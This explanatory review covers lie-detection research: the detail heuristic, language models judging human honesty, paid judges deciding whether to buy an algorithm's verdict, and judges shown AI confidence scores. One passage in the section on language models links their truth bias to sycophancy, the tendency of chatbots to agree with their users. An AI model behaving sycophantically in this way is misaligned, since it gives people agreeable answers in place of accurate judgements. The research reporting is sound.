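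In the first of their three experiments, 109 people watched videos or read transcripts of 12 interviews from Study 6. Those using the detail rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for those judging freely. Accuracy was 58.2% for transcripts and 55.1% for video, too small a difference to show that seeing the speaker lowers accuracy.

The next two experiments tested whether the rule still worked when appearances were misleading. Lob and colleagues chose four truth-tellers who looked away from the interviewer 80% of the time on average, and four liars who did so only 29% of the time. In a neutral set of eight videos, truth-tellers and liars both looked away a little over half the time. The third experiment added a group of participants who judged by gaze alone.

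| Method | Neutral videos, second experiment | Misleading videos, second experiment | Neutral videos, third experiment | Misleading videos, third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail rule | 83.5% | 59.5% | 79.3% | 68.0% |
| Free judgement | 57.1% | 56.8% | about 58% | 39.4% |
| Gaze rule | not tested | not tested | 52.2% | 19.0% |

(The 58% is calculated from the free judges' overall average of 48.2%.)

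In the second experiment, the misleading videos eliminated the detail rule's advantage. In the third, with more participants, the rule was still less accurate on those videos but far better than free judgement. Lob and colleagues conclude that the rule reduces the effect of misleading behaviour but does not remove it.

Gaze may not be responsible for all of that drop, because detail was also a weaker guide to honesty in the misleading set. The original interviewers had given truths an average detail rating of 7 and lies 3 in the neutral set, compared with 6.5 and 4.5 in the misleading set. The free judges' results are better evidence of an effect of gaze. A weaker cue alone can lower accuracy only as far as 50%, but theirs fell to 39%, so something must have misled them.

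### When detail stops working

The nine studies have many judges but few speakers. They draw on three collections of statements, all by students describing where they had just been on or near a campus. Lob and colleagues reused the third collection. These collections favour the heuristic because the truth-tellers had a recent event to describe and no reason to hold back, and because the interviewers in Study 6 encouraged them to say as much as possible. Verschuere and colleagues accept that the heuristic applies only to memories of events, told by people willing and able to be specific.

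Detail is much less useful outside alibis. Lob and colleagues cite an average d of 0.94 for alibis but about 0.3 across deception research in general. If scores for detail follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would give an accuracy of about 68% for alibis and 56% in general, which is barely better than the 54% people manage with no advice.

Liars can also add detail, especially if they know what the judge looks for. One referee remarked that anyone who spreads lies professionally could do this. Verschuere and colleagues answer that it is risky, because each added detail gives an investigator something else to check. This answer is reasonable for a police interview, where someone might look at the camera footage, but much weaker when a reader has only the text. The detail ratings in these studies don't distinguish false details from true ones. The students in Study 6 also knew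 that someone would assess whether their accounts could be checked, which may have discouraged them from inventing much.

Some honest people say very little, and a fixed cut-off will treat them as liars. Judges are probably responding partly to length. In the neutral videos chosen by Lob and colleagues, truthful accounts averaged 694 words and deceptive ones 262. One possible remedy, discussed by Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021) in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, is to use the proportion of details that can be checked instead of their number. Another is to compare the statement with a truthful one by the same speaker. *The impact of model statements on verbal differences between truth and lies* (2026) tests that approach by having people describe two crime videos, the first always truthfully and the other either truthfully or deceptively. Both methods take more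 than a quick rating, and the second requires a statement already known to be true.

The cut-off depends on the kind of statement. When Verschuere and colleagues shortened the transcripts to their first 30% for Study 9, the average detail rating for truths fell from 6.9 to 6.4, much closer to the cut-off of six. The plans for the coming week that Kleinberg and Verschuere collected averaged only about 50 words, so a judge might rate nearly all of them below six and call nearly everyone a liar. A lower cut-off might not solve the problem, because the lies in that collection were slightly longer than the truths. Judges also usually rated 8 to 16 statements about similar events, so Brennen and Magnussen's worry about judging many statements in a row applies here. Somebody judging a single statement would need a cut-off from earlier statements of the same kind whose honesty is known.

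## General-purpose language models as judges of honesty

Anyone can paste a statement into a chatbot and ask whether its writer is lying. The user doesn't have to collect labelled statements first, but the chatbot then has no such examples to learn from.

### Asking instead of training

A chatbot's language model learns from general text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. The user writes a request, called a prompt, and adds the statement to be judged. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which only describe the task, from few-shot prompts, which also include labelled examples.

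Miah and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, giving it up to ten labelled reviews as examples each time. It was right 68.4% of the time with random examples and 74.5% with the examples most similar to the review being judged. The labels of the similar examples partly revealed the answer, because about seven of the ten reviews closest to a fake one were also fake. Meta's Llama 3.1 was right 62.9% of the time with examples in the prompt and 92.3% after fine-tuning on labelled reviews, so most of its ability to identify fakes came from fine-tuning.

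The user of a trained classifier can choose its threshold. A chatbot usually just answers "truthful" or "deceptive". It has an implicit threshold, but the user doesn't know where it is and may move it by accident when rewording the prompt.

Researchers can get a score from an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) labelled two possible answers A and B and measured how likely the model was to produce each letter. They swapped the letters and averaged the results, in case the model preferred one letter. Researchers could calculate an AUC from scores like these, but the studies of honesty below report only verdicts.

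### Three wordings of the same question

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) provided the first evidence of a strong truth bias in language models. People and three models (GPT-3.5, an early version of Google's Bard, and GPT-4 through a service called ChatSonic) made nearly 1,000 judgements in total. The people called 59% to 64% of statements truthful, depending on the prompt, and were right 50% to 53% of the time. The models called 67% to 99% of statements truthful.

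Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, tested eight mostly newer models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, using three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In another, they warned that the text might be deceptive, and in the last, they stated that half of the texts were deceptive. The table shows the share of statements judged truthful, with accuracy in brackets. The first two rows are Markowitz and Hancock's results, which also cover statements other than hotel reviews.

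| Judge | Neutral | Warned of deception | Told that half are lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 63.9% (52.6%) | no figure | 59.3% (50.1%) |
| GPT-3.5, Bard and GPT-4 combined | 99.4% (51.4%) | 97.2% (53.2%) | 66.7% (61.3%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.0% (55.0%) | 51.5% (51.5%) | 21.5% (50.5%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% (54.5%) | 93.0% (55.0%) | 85.0% (62.0%) |
| o3 | 57.5% (67.0%) | 49.5% (74.5%) | 56.5% (67.0%) |
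| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.5% (69.5%) | 29.0% (59.5%) | 39.0% (63.0%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.5% (52.5%) | 69.0% (61.0%) | 74.5% (56.5%) |

The wording can turn a trusting judge into a suspicious one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet called two thirds of the reviews truthful under the neutral prompt but fewer than a third after the warning, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. The same warning raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 by 7.5 points. (With 200 reviews, each accuracy figure is uncertain by six or seven points in either direction.)

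An extreme threshold can also make a model look less able than it is. When told in the prompt that half of the reviews were deceptive, GPT-4.1 labelled only 30 of the 200 as fake, and 27 of those were fake. Its accuracy was only 62% because it missed the other 73 fakes. If its underlying scores for fake and genuine reviews follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 74%, close to o3's best result. This estimate is rough because it depends on just three genuine reviews that were labelled fake.

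Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are less truth-biased than other models but more so than people. The reasoning models they tested called 59.3% of reviews truthful on average, compared with 71.0% for the others. But 59.3% is no higher than the range that Markowitz and Hancock found for people. DeepSeek's models also showed the opposite pattern, with its reasoning model, R1, more truth-biased than its non-reasoning model, V3, under all three prompts.

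At their best, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much more accurate than people usually are. This accuracy may not carry over to other lies, since the people who wrote the fake reviews had never seen the hotel. The reviews have also been public since 2011, so they may have been in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues think this made no measurable difference, but they didn't test it.

### Trusting about friends, suspicious about cheating

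The bias also depends on what people are talking about. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. Higley (2025) reports in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* that the model made more than 19,000 judgements, some from video and some from sound alone.

When people described their feelings about friends, Gemini 1.5 Flash called 71.7% of the statements truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. When people denied cheating in a game, the model judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. In one of these experiments, it identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, those rates give an accuracy of 52.7%, so the high lie detection rate came almost entirely from the model's tendency to label most statements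 as lies.

The model did worst on interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time. Cohen's *Can AI detect when a person is lying* reports an accuracy of 42.7% for interviews lasting a little over two minutes. Accuracy fell to 15.9% with a realistic base rate, where most speakers were honest, because the model called most honest speakers liars. Judging every speaker to be honest would have been far more accurate.

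Markowitz and Levine also told the model to judge as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, among other roles. These roles made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias.

### Seven theories of deception as instructions

Perhaps a model would do better if it knew what psychologists have learned about lying. In August 2026, Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested this with seven theories. They asked each theory's developer, or a scholar close to it, for its most important works, and chose the works themselves where nobody supplied them. (Levine, whose truth-default theory was one of the seven, did not build the system or calculate the results.)

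A program divided the resulting 50 works into 5,808 passages. For each statement, it searched one theory's passages for similar words and meaning, then added the six closest matches to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In the comparison runs, the prompt contained a summary of the theory's main principles but no passages.

GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each judged 700 statements. The statements, all presented as text, were 200 hotel reviews, 200 descriptions of friends, 121 courtroom statements and 179 interviews about cheating. Each model judged every statement using each of seven theories, both with and without passages, for a total of 39,200 judgements.

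Overall accuracy was 54.6%, about the same as the human average, and the passages made almost no difference (54.5% with them and 54.6% without). Always answering "truthful" would have been right 59.4% of the time, because 416 of the 700 statements were true. The models called 58.3% of statements truthful, very close to the actual share. On the three collections with a roughly even mix of lies and truths, accuracy averaged about 57%.

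The last two columns of the table show the hotel reviews, half of which were fake, in the runs without passages.

| Theory and its main idea | Judged truthful | Accuracy | Reviews judged truthful | Accuracy on reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details and complications: honest accounts contain more of both | 46.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 70.6% |
| Leakage: hidden emotions show in the face and behaviour | 55.7% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 63.0% |
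| Four-factor theory: arousal, emotion, effort and self-control produce cues | 58.3% | 53.2% | 82.8% | 60.5% |
| Interpersonal deception theory: liars and listeners adapt to each other | 58.9% | 50.9% | 91.6% | 57.4% |
| Information manipulation theory: liars covertly break the rules of conversation | 68.2% | 52.7% | 92.4% | 56.4% |
| Truth-default theory: people are mostly honest and presume honesty | 88.1% | 57.9% | 98.1% | 51.6% |
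| Verifiability approach: honest people give details that others can check | 32.2% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 71.9% |

The share of statements judged truthful varied by 56 points between theories, while accuracy varied by only eight. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they lacked useful evidence, but didn't give them better evidence. In effect, it moved the threshold for calling a statement a lie. With the verifiability approach, the models caught 78% of lies but accused 61% of honest people, compared with 13% and 11% with truth-default theory.

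Different thresholds can also explain most of the difference in accuracy on the hotel reviews. The two theories about detail did best, but they also led the models to call close to half of the reviews truthful, which is the correct share. Their higher accuracy therefore may not support Verschuere and colleagues' advice to concentrate on detail. If the models' underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for each of the seven theories would give an accuracy between 67% and 75%. Even with truth-default theory, the models' scores seem to have contained useful information about which reviews were fake, although the models called almost all the reviews genuine.

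Accuracy can change even more when the mix of true and false statements is uneven. In one set of cheating interviews, 94 of 112 denials were true. Given passages on truth-default theory, the models labelled 86% of the denials truthful and were right 74% of the time. Given passages on interpersonal deception theory, they labelled 22% truthful and were right 29% of the time. With equal numbers of true and false denials, their detection rates would give accuracies of about 50% and 46%, so neither version could reliably distinguish true denials from false ones.

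The models' overall lack of truth bias also hides large biases in opposite directions. Averaged over all seven theories, they called 78% of the hotel reviews truthful, when only half were. In that set of cheating interviews, they called only 41% of the denials truthful, when 84% were. Gemini 1.5 Flash had also tended to judge denials of cheating as false, so the pattern isn't limited to one model or to video.

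Every prompt in the study included some theory, so the results don't show how these models would judge without one. The statistical tests also exaggerate the precision of the results, because they treat 39,200 judgements of the same 700 statements as independent observations.

### Human text or the prompt?

Human judges also show truth bias and near-chance accuracy. Markowitz and Hancock suggest that the models acquired their truth bias from the human writing they were trained on. People usually take others' honesty for granted when they write, so a model that learns to imitate their writing might do the same.

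Miah and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to explain its verdicts on hotel reviews, and examined 86 explanations that mentioned specific detail. The model judged all 67 reviews that it considered short on detail to be fake, although 13 were genuine. It also tended to treat vagueness and hesitation as signs of lying, as many people do. But it gave these reasons after its verdicts, so the verdicts may not have been based on them.

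Other results are harder to explain by training on human text alone. Under the neutral prompt, the earliest models called 99% of statements truthful, far more than people did. GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo come from the same company and presumably learned from similar text, but GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of the hotel reviews truthful and GPT-3.5 Turbo called 53% truthful. Telling people that half of the statements were lies reduced the share they judged truthful by less than five points, while telling the earliest models the same thing reduced their share by 33 points. The models' thresholds for calling a statement truthful are much less stable than people's.

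Truth bias could also come from the later training that makes models helpful. Barkett and colleagues link it to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Sycophancy can't fully explain the bias, because a neutral prompt doesn't reveal which answer the user would like. But training that rewards agreeable answers might make a model less likely to accuse anyone of lying, as social pressure may do with people. None of these studies tested the same model before and after this training, which would help to separate the two explanations.

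A language model that has a similar bias to people gives stronger evidence of a human-like process than one that has similar accuracy, because any judge with little useful information will score close to 50% on an even mix of honest and dishonest statements.

### The newest models

The newest models in these tests of human lies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In the theory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three models and classified more statements as truthful. No published test on human lies seems to include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, so the results above may underestimate how well chatbots can now judge honesty.

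The closest evidence from other recent models concerns promises. Zhang and colleagues used records of 42 people playing a game with GPT-4o. Both sides gained from cooperating, but either could gain more by betraying the other. Before each decision, the players could say what they would do. Eight open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then predicted what the players actually did.

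Without the conversation, the models correctly predicted 76% of the rounds where players kept their word and 65% of those where they broke it. With the conversation, accuracy rose to 95% when players kept their word but fell to 17% when they broke it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 73% to 74%, because players usually kept their word.

The models especially overestimated the chance that a player would follow through after announcing a choice they had not yet made in that game. Their average estimate was 69%, but players followed through only 40% of the time. Some of these players may have changed their minds instead of lying, so the experiment doesn't measure lie detection directly. The models were also fairly small and answered without intermediate reasoning, so it's unclear whether a stronger model would overestimate as much.

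## Paid judges offered an algorithm's verdict

Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges could overrule the classifier but could not choose whether to see its score. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), some judges could decide whether to buy a prediction. Accusing a writer of lying also cost that writer money, so judges had a reason to hesitate.

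### Weekend plans and a suspicious algorithm

The researchers asked 986 people online to describe something they really planned to do the following weekend. They then asked each person, without warning, to pretend that somebody else's activity was their own. Writers earned £2 if a judge believed their lie. After excluding people who gave unclear or very short answers, the researchers had 1,536 statements from 768 writers, with one truthful statement and one lie from each.

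The lies could be as specific as the truths. In the supplement by von Schenk and colleagues, two people describe a trip to Disney World. The truthful writer looks forward to the food at a festival and a favourite ride, while the liar worries that ice storms in North Carolina will close the airport. In the set that judges saw, lies and truths had almost the same average length, about 73 words, so length did not help judges tell them apart.

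The algorithm was a version of BERT that the researchers fine-tuned and tested with five-fold cross-validation. It was right 66.86% of the time. It called 64% of statements lies, although only half were, so it caught 80.78% of lies but recognised only 52.94% of truths. People usually lean the other way. (Everyone wrote the truth first and the lie second, so the algorithm may have partly learned to recognise a person's second piece of writing.)

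### Four groups of judges

Each of 2,040 judges read one of 510 statements and called it true or false. They knew that half of the statements were lies. A correct verdict earned them 50p on top of £1.20 for taking part. They read in the instructions that any writer they accused would lose £2, whether or not the accusation was right. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper by von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023), *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*.

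The researchers divided the judges at random into four equal groups. The first worked alone and didn't know an algorithm existed. The second always saw the algorithm's prediction, "true" or "false", before deciding. Comparing these two groups shows the effect of receiving a prediction without asking for it.

Judges in the other two groups could buy the prediction for 5p and knew that it might be unavailable. In one group, every buyer received it. In the other, no buyer did, and the researchers refunded the 5p. Withholding the prediction shows how people who want it judge without it. If these people still make more accusations than other judges, they are more suspicious in general. Comparing them with buyers who received the prediction shows its effect on people who wanted it.

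| Who judged | Accuracy | Statements called lies | Accusations that were right | Lies caught | Honest writers accused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm | 46.5% | 19.2% | 40.8% | 15.7% | 22.7% |
| Prediction always shown | 56.5% | 30.4% | 60.6% | 36.9% | 23.9% |
| Prediction for sale but withheld | 48.4% | 23.1% | 46.6% | 21.6% | 24.7% |
| Prediction for sale | 50.8% | 31.8% | 51.2% | 32.5% | 31.0% |
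| Algorithm alone | 66.9% | 63.9% | 63.2% | 80.8% | 47.1% |

Only the judges who always saw the prediction did significantly better than chance. They caught more than twice as many lies as judges working alone and accused hardly any more honest people. This is a better result than Kleinberg and Verschuere's, whose judges did no better with the classifier's score than without it, but it is still ten points below the algorithm's own accuracy. (Bartsch (2024), in *AI in Lie Detection*, a university press release, gives this group's accuracy as 60.1%, which doesn't match the paper.)

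Offering the prediction for sale raised accusations about as much as showing it to everyone, but it didn't produce the same gain in accuracy. Only 31% of the judges in that group bought a prediction, and the rest never saw one.

### Buying a prediction and being shown one

Judges who bought the prediction nearly always followed it.

| | Bought the prediction | Always shown it |
| --- | --- | --- |
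| Accused the writer after a "false" prediction | 84.9% | 40.2% |
| Accused the writer after a "true" prediction | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Agreed with the prediction overall | 88.1% | 57.1% |

The buyers don't seem to have been much more suspicious to begin with. When the researchers withheld the prediction, would-be buyers accused 28% of writers and the other judges in their group accused 21%. The difference wasn't significant, but with so few buyers the true gap could be as large as 15 points. Would-be buyers who received a prediction accused 58%, so most of the increase came from the prediction.

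Agreement isn't quite the same as obedience, because a judge may have reached the same verdict anyway. Without a prediction, about 72% of would-be buyers called the statement true. After a "false" prediction only 15% did, which suggests that about four in five of those who would have cleared the writer changed their minds. Among judges who were simply shown the prediction, the corresponding fall is from 81% to 60%, or about one in four. (This assumes that, left to themselves, judges would accuse equally often whatever the algorithm had predicted.)

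The same calculation casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Von Schenk and colleagues report that judges who were always shown the prediction followed it 87% of the time when it was "true" but only 40% when it was "false", and infer that people prefer advice that doesn't require them to accuse anyone. But these judges would have called about 81% of statements true without advice. A "true" prediction changed only about one in three of the judgements that would otherwise have been "false", not much more than the one in four that a "false" prediction changed among those that would otherwise have been "true".

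Why did buyers follow the algorithm so much more? Perhaps only people who were ready to follow it bought it. The researchers point out that the results for judges who were always shown the prediction are what one would expect if the third who would have bought it followed it and everybody else ignored it:

accusations after a "false" prediction = 0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% = 40%

On this account, people who already trust the algorithm choose to buy its prediction, and buying doesn't make them more likely to follow it. But paying could also commit buyers to using the prediction, and the researchers suggest that a free prediction might attract more users, who would follow it less closely. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because nobody asked the judges who always saw the prediction whether they wanted it. A better test would ask every judge whether they wanted the prediction,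 then show or withhold it at random regardless of the answer.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that self-selection matters. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip. Those who requested a chatbot's advice already had more confidence in it and less in themselves. In a second study, which assigned the advice at random, receiving it raised people's confidence in both the chatbot and themselves. Advice can therefore affect confidence even when people haven't chosen to receive it, although greater confidence in a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean following its advice.

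In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), advice had very similar effects whether it was available on request or shown automatically. Participants answered hard questions about details in films, and the AI's answers were almost always wrong. With no money at stake, correct answers fell from 28% to 11% when people could request advice and from 27% to 7% when it appeared automatically. This need not contradict the lie-detection result. The advice was free, and people who could request it did so for more than five of the six questions, so the option to request it couldn't do much to separate trusting people from sceptical ones.

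### Why so few judges bought it

Von Schenk and colleagues attribute the low demand to algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to use algorithms even when they would help. The payments offer a simpler explanation. A judge who guesses can expect to earn 25p, while one who follows the algorithm can expect about 33p, or 28p after the fee. Judges couldn't work this out, because they knew only that the algorithm was "moderately" better than the average person. If they took that to mean less than 60% accuracy, buying it would have seemed a waste of money. In practice, buyers earned an average bonus of about 24p after the fee, the same as judges in their group who didn't buy.

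Judges were more likely to buy the algorithm's prediction if they thought it was better than the average person or better than themselves, and less likely if they expected it to make many false accusations. Their opinion of its overall accuracy made no significant difference. However, judges answered these questions after finding out whether their own verdict was right, so some buyers' answers may have reflected how much the prediction had just helped them.

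### The cost of an accusation

Judges working alone called only 19% of statements lies, although they knew that half were, so a mistaken belief that lies were rare can't explain the low figure. People don't generally seem to overestimate each other's honesty either. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* describes research in which people overestimated the share of others who behave dishonestly by about 14 percentage points.

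The researchers' explanation is that a false accusation damages the reputation of the accused, and the accuser may have to answer for the mistake. Somebody who is bad at spotting lies is therefore safer not accusing anyone. The payments in the experiment create the same incentive on a small scale. A judge with no idea whether a statement is true can expect 25p from either answer, but answering "lie" also costs the writer £2.

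This could also explain why many judges ignored a "false" prediction. About 63% of the statements that the algorithm classified as false were lies, so accusing the writer of lying raised a judge's expected bonus from about 18p to 32p. A judge who cared a tenth as much about the writer's money as about their own would still have chosen "true". Such a judge also had no reason to buy a prediction, since neither prediction would change their verdict. This may partly explain why the people who did buy one were so willing to act on it.

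The evidence for this explanation is indirect, however. Truth-default theory also predicts few accusations, and the researchers didn't vary the £2 penalty or include a group whose accusations harmed nobody. Comparisons with earlier experiments are inconclusive. In Markowitz and Hancock's study, people who knew that half of the statements were lies called 41% of the statements lies, about twice the rate here. But Kleinberg and Verschuere's unaided judges called only about 23% of statements lies (on averaged ratings), even though the verdict didn't affect how much the writers were paid.

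The experiment also provides little evidence about how the consequences accusers face affect their judgements. The judges were strangers taking part online, and nobody would confront them about a mistake. The researchers suggest that an algorithm might let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto the machine. If so, judges who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation might have been keener to buy a prediction, but expected guilt had no significant relation to buying. The published analysis doesn't report whether judges who expected to feel more guilt made fewer accusations, which would be a more direct test.

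According to PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, Loconte and colleagues later suggested that one reason judges resist an AI's confident accusations is that accusing someone can have bad social consequences. However, their task was hypothetical, and judges earned no reward for accurate verdicts.

### How many honest people stand accused

The algorithm called 120 of the 255 truthful statements lies. Judges working alone did the same to 58 of 255. For every hundred people of each kind, the accusations would be:

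| Who judges | Liars accused | Honest people accused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 16 | 23 |
| Algorithm | 81 | 47 |

Replacing the judges with the algorithm would therefore catch 65 more of every hundred liars and accuse 24 more of every hundred honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the accused and how many people are lying. If one writer in ten were lying, only 16% of the algorithm's accusations would be right.

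Buyers accused honest writers about as often as the algorithm did. The 160 buyers who received a prediction made 93 accusations and reached 93 correct verdicts. Both counts include the lies they caught. The remaining accusations were of honest writers, and the remaining correct verdicts cleared honest writers, so buyers accused exactly half of the honest writers they judged. Would-be buyers who didn't receive the prediction accused 31% of honest writers.

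Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2022) released the first version of the research under almost the same title and reported similar results for people who chose to use the algorithm. Their rate of false accusations rose by 18 percentage points, but their chance of missing a lie fell by 36 points.

Many of these false accusations result from the algorithm's threshold, which the researchers could have changed. If its scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, a higher threshold could have limited false accusations to 23 per hundred, the same rate as people judging unaided. The algorithm would still have caught about 58 liars per hundred, compared with 16 for people.

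Wider use of the algorithm could make accusations much more common. In simulations, von Schenk and colleagues estimate that judges would call more than half of all statements lies if 90% of judges used it. This assumes that new users would follow the algorithm as closely as the people who bought it in the experiment. The experiment's results suggest they would follow it less closely, since judges who were always shown the prediction called only 30% of statements lies.

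### One statement, one word of advice

Each judge gave only one verdict, so Brennen and Magnussen's concern about judging many statements in a row does not apply. But the judges could not learn from experience how reliable the algorithm was. A regular user might trust it more after a few successes, or stop using it after one bad mistake.

Judges had to choose between true and false. The researchers preferred this because people in everyday life either accuse somebody or don't, and because payments based on a graded answer would have been harder to understand. But a judge who strongly suspected a lie and wanted to spare the writer £2 gave the same answer as one who believed every word. A slider alongside the verdict would have helped to separate judges' beliefs from their willingness to accuse.

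The prediction didn't include the algorithm's level of confidence, so judges couldn't limit their accusations to the statements it rated most likely to be false. They also didn't know that the algorithm was right about two thirds of the time.

Telling people how accurate an adviser is can protect them from a poor one. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of an old television show. Participants decided which of three contestants was telling the truth about who they were, and could then switch to an AI's guess. For some, the AI was right only 20% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Those who didn't know this became less accurate than they had been on their own, but telling people the figure prevented the loss. When the AI was right 60% of the time, people relied on it to a similar degree and improved whether or not they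 knew its accuracy. Participants had assumed the AI would be good, so they needed to be told its accuracy only when it was poor.

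## Judges shown how confident the AI is

Unlike von Schenk and colleagues, Loconte and colleagues told their 373 judges how often the AI was right and showed them its confidence in every verdict. They expected judges to follow a good AI more closely when it was confident, but ratings were further from the AI's score when its confidence was high, especially when it had labelled a statement a lie. The data support a weaker claim than the paper's title, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*.

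Loconte's doctoral thesis, *Opportunities and Challenges of Automated Verbal Deception Detection* (2026), includes a chapter based on the journal version. The chapter's main figures match those of the December 2025 preprint.

### Lies inside true stories

An embedded lie is false information in an otherwise true account, such as an exaggeration in an insurance claim about a real accident. According to *Cues to deception*, most people tend to lie this way. It mentions a convicted murderer who told the truth about one part of the day and lied about another.

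The judges read statements from a collection by Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*. Each writer described a real event truthfully, described it again with a reason to lie, and then marked the parts they had made up. The preprint, *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), reports an average of five lies per deceptive account, making up about a third of its words. In one pair, a driver describes a car that ignored a stop sign and hit theirs. The deceptive version, meant to get more money for the damage, adds that the driver's mother had a badly hurt leg and that the other driver refused to accept blame. Both versions mention a dog, slow traffic and the junction.

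These lies are hard for classifiers too. The best trained model, a fine-tuned Llama 3, was right 64% of the time. In 2023, Loconte and colleagues had fine-tuned a FLAN-T5 model on statements about opinions, experiences and plans. Its accuracy fell from 79% on those statements to 56% when it was tested with embedded lies. About 36% of the embedded lies drew on things that had happened to the writer on another occasion, which may be one reason they are hard to detect.

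### One slider for the AI, another for the judge

Loconte and colleagues used 406 of these accounts, which were about surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines at work. Half were deceptive. Each judge rated ten accounts and, before each one, read why the writer might have lied, for example to get extra compensation from a health insurer.

The researchers created the AI's verdicts without a classifier, by reversing enough of the correct labels to make the AI right 54% of the time for one group of judges and 89% for the other. Judges learned only at the end that the AI was fictitious.

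The AI's score appeared on a slider from −50 (deceptive) to +50 (truthful). A score within 9 points of the midpoint counted as "indecisive" and one at least 40 points away as "very confident", with three levels in between. Judges answered on a matching slider that started at 0, so leaving it there didn't mean agreeing with the AI. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, the slider started at the machine's score.

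The main measure was the difference between the two sliders:

deviation = judge's rating − AI's score

If the AI's score is −30 and the judge's rating is −10, the deviation is +20. A positive deviation means the judge rated the statement as more truthful than the AI did.

Judges deviated by an average of 19.4 points towards truth when the AI's verdict was "lie", and by an average of 5.3 points towards deception when it was "truth". The table gives the averages for each level of confidence.

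| Distance of AI's score from 0 | 54% AI, "lie" | 54% AI, "truth" | 89% AI, "lie" | 89% AI, "truth" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | +5.8 | +6.1 | +7.9 | +8.2 |
| 10 to 19 | +15.9 | +0.1 | +11.6 | +4.6 |
| 20 to 29 | +21.0 | −10.2 | +14.9 | −3.7 |
| 30 to 39 | +27.2 | −12.1 | +25.2 | −8.5 |
| 40 to 50 | +39.5 | −22.6 | +26.4 | −15.1 |

### The effect on detection

The good AI's scores had an AUC of 0.90, but the ratings of the judges who saw them had an AUC of only 0.76, so these judges would have done much better by copying the AI. With the poor AI, the judges' AUC was 0.57 and the AI's was 0.54, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

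PsyPost reported the AUC of 0.76 as a detection rate of 76%, and Loconte and colleagues also call it accuracy in their discussion. If the judges' ratings of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would judge about 69% of statements correctly.

Nobody judged the statements without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. But people alone usually have an AUC of about 0.57, so the judges with the good AI almost certainly used it. Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, who could freely overrule a classifier, performed at chance level. Being told the AI's accuracy may have made people more willing to use it. But this AI was also much better than the earlier classifier, which had an AUC of 0.75, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of telling people the accuracy.

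Loconte and colleagues suggest that information about accuracy and confidence can discourage people from blindly following an accusation. Their experiment can't show this, because every judge received both kinds of information.

### Ignoring the AI can look like rejecting it

A judge who leaves every rating at 0 deviates by 5 points from a score of −5 and by 45 points from a score of −45. The deviation is nine times as large for the confident accusation, although the judge hasn't reacted to the AI.

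Judges who partly follow the AI produce a weaker version of the same pattern. If they move halfway from their own opinion to the AI's score, their ratings will usually end up further from extreme scores than from moderate ones. The ends of the slider add to this. A score of −45 has only 5 points of slider on one side and 95 on the other, so even careless placement tends to bring the rating closer to the middle.

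This pull towards the middle affects both verdicts. Reluctance to accuse people would instead move ratings towards truth whichever verdict the AI gave. Two simple formulas separate these effects:

pull to the middle = (deviation after "lie" − deviation after "truth") / 2

shift towards truth = (deviation after "lie" + deviation after "truth") / 2

For the overall averages, the pull is (19.4 + 5.3) / 2, or about 12 points, and the shift is (19.4 − 5.3) / 2, or about 7 points. The paper does not include this calculation, but its supplement has the averages needed to repeat it for each confidence level.

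| Distance of AI's score from 0 | Pull, 54% AI | Shift, 54% AI | Pull, 89% AI | Shift, 89% AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 9 | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.2 | 8.0 |
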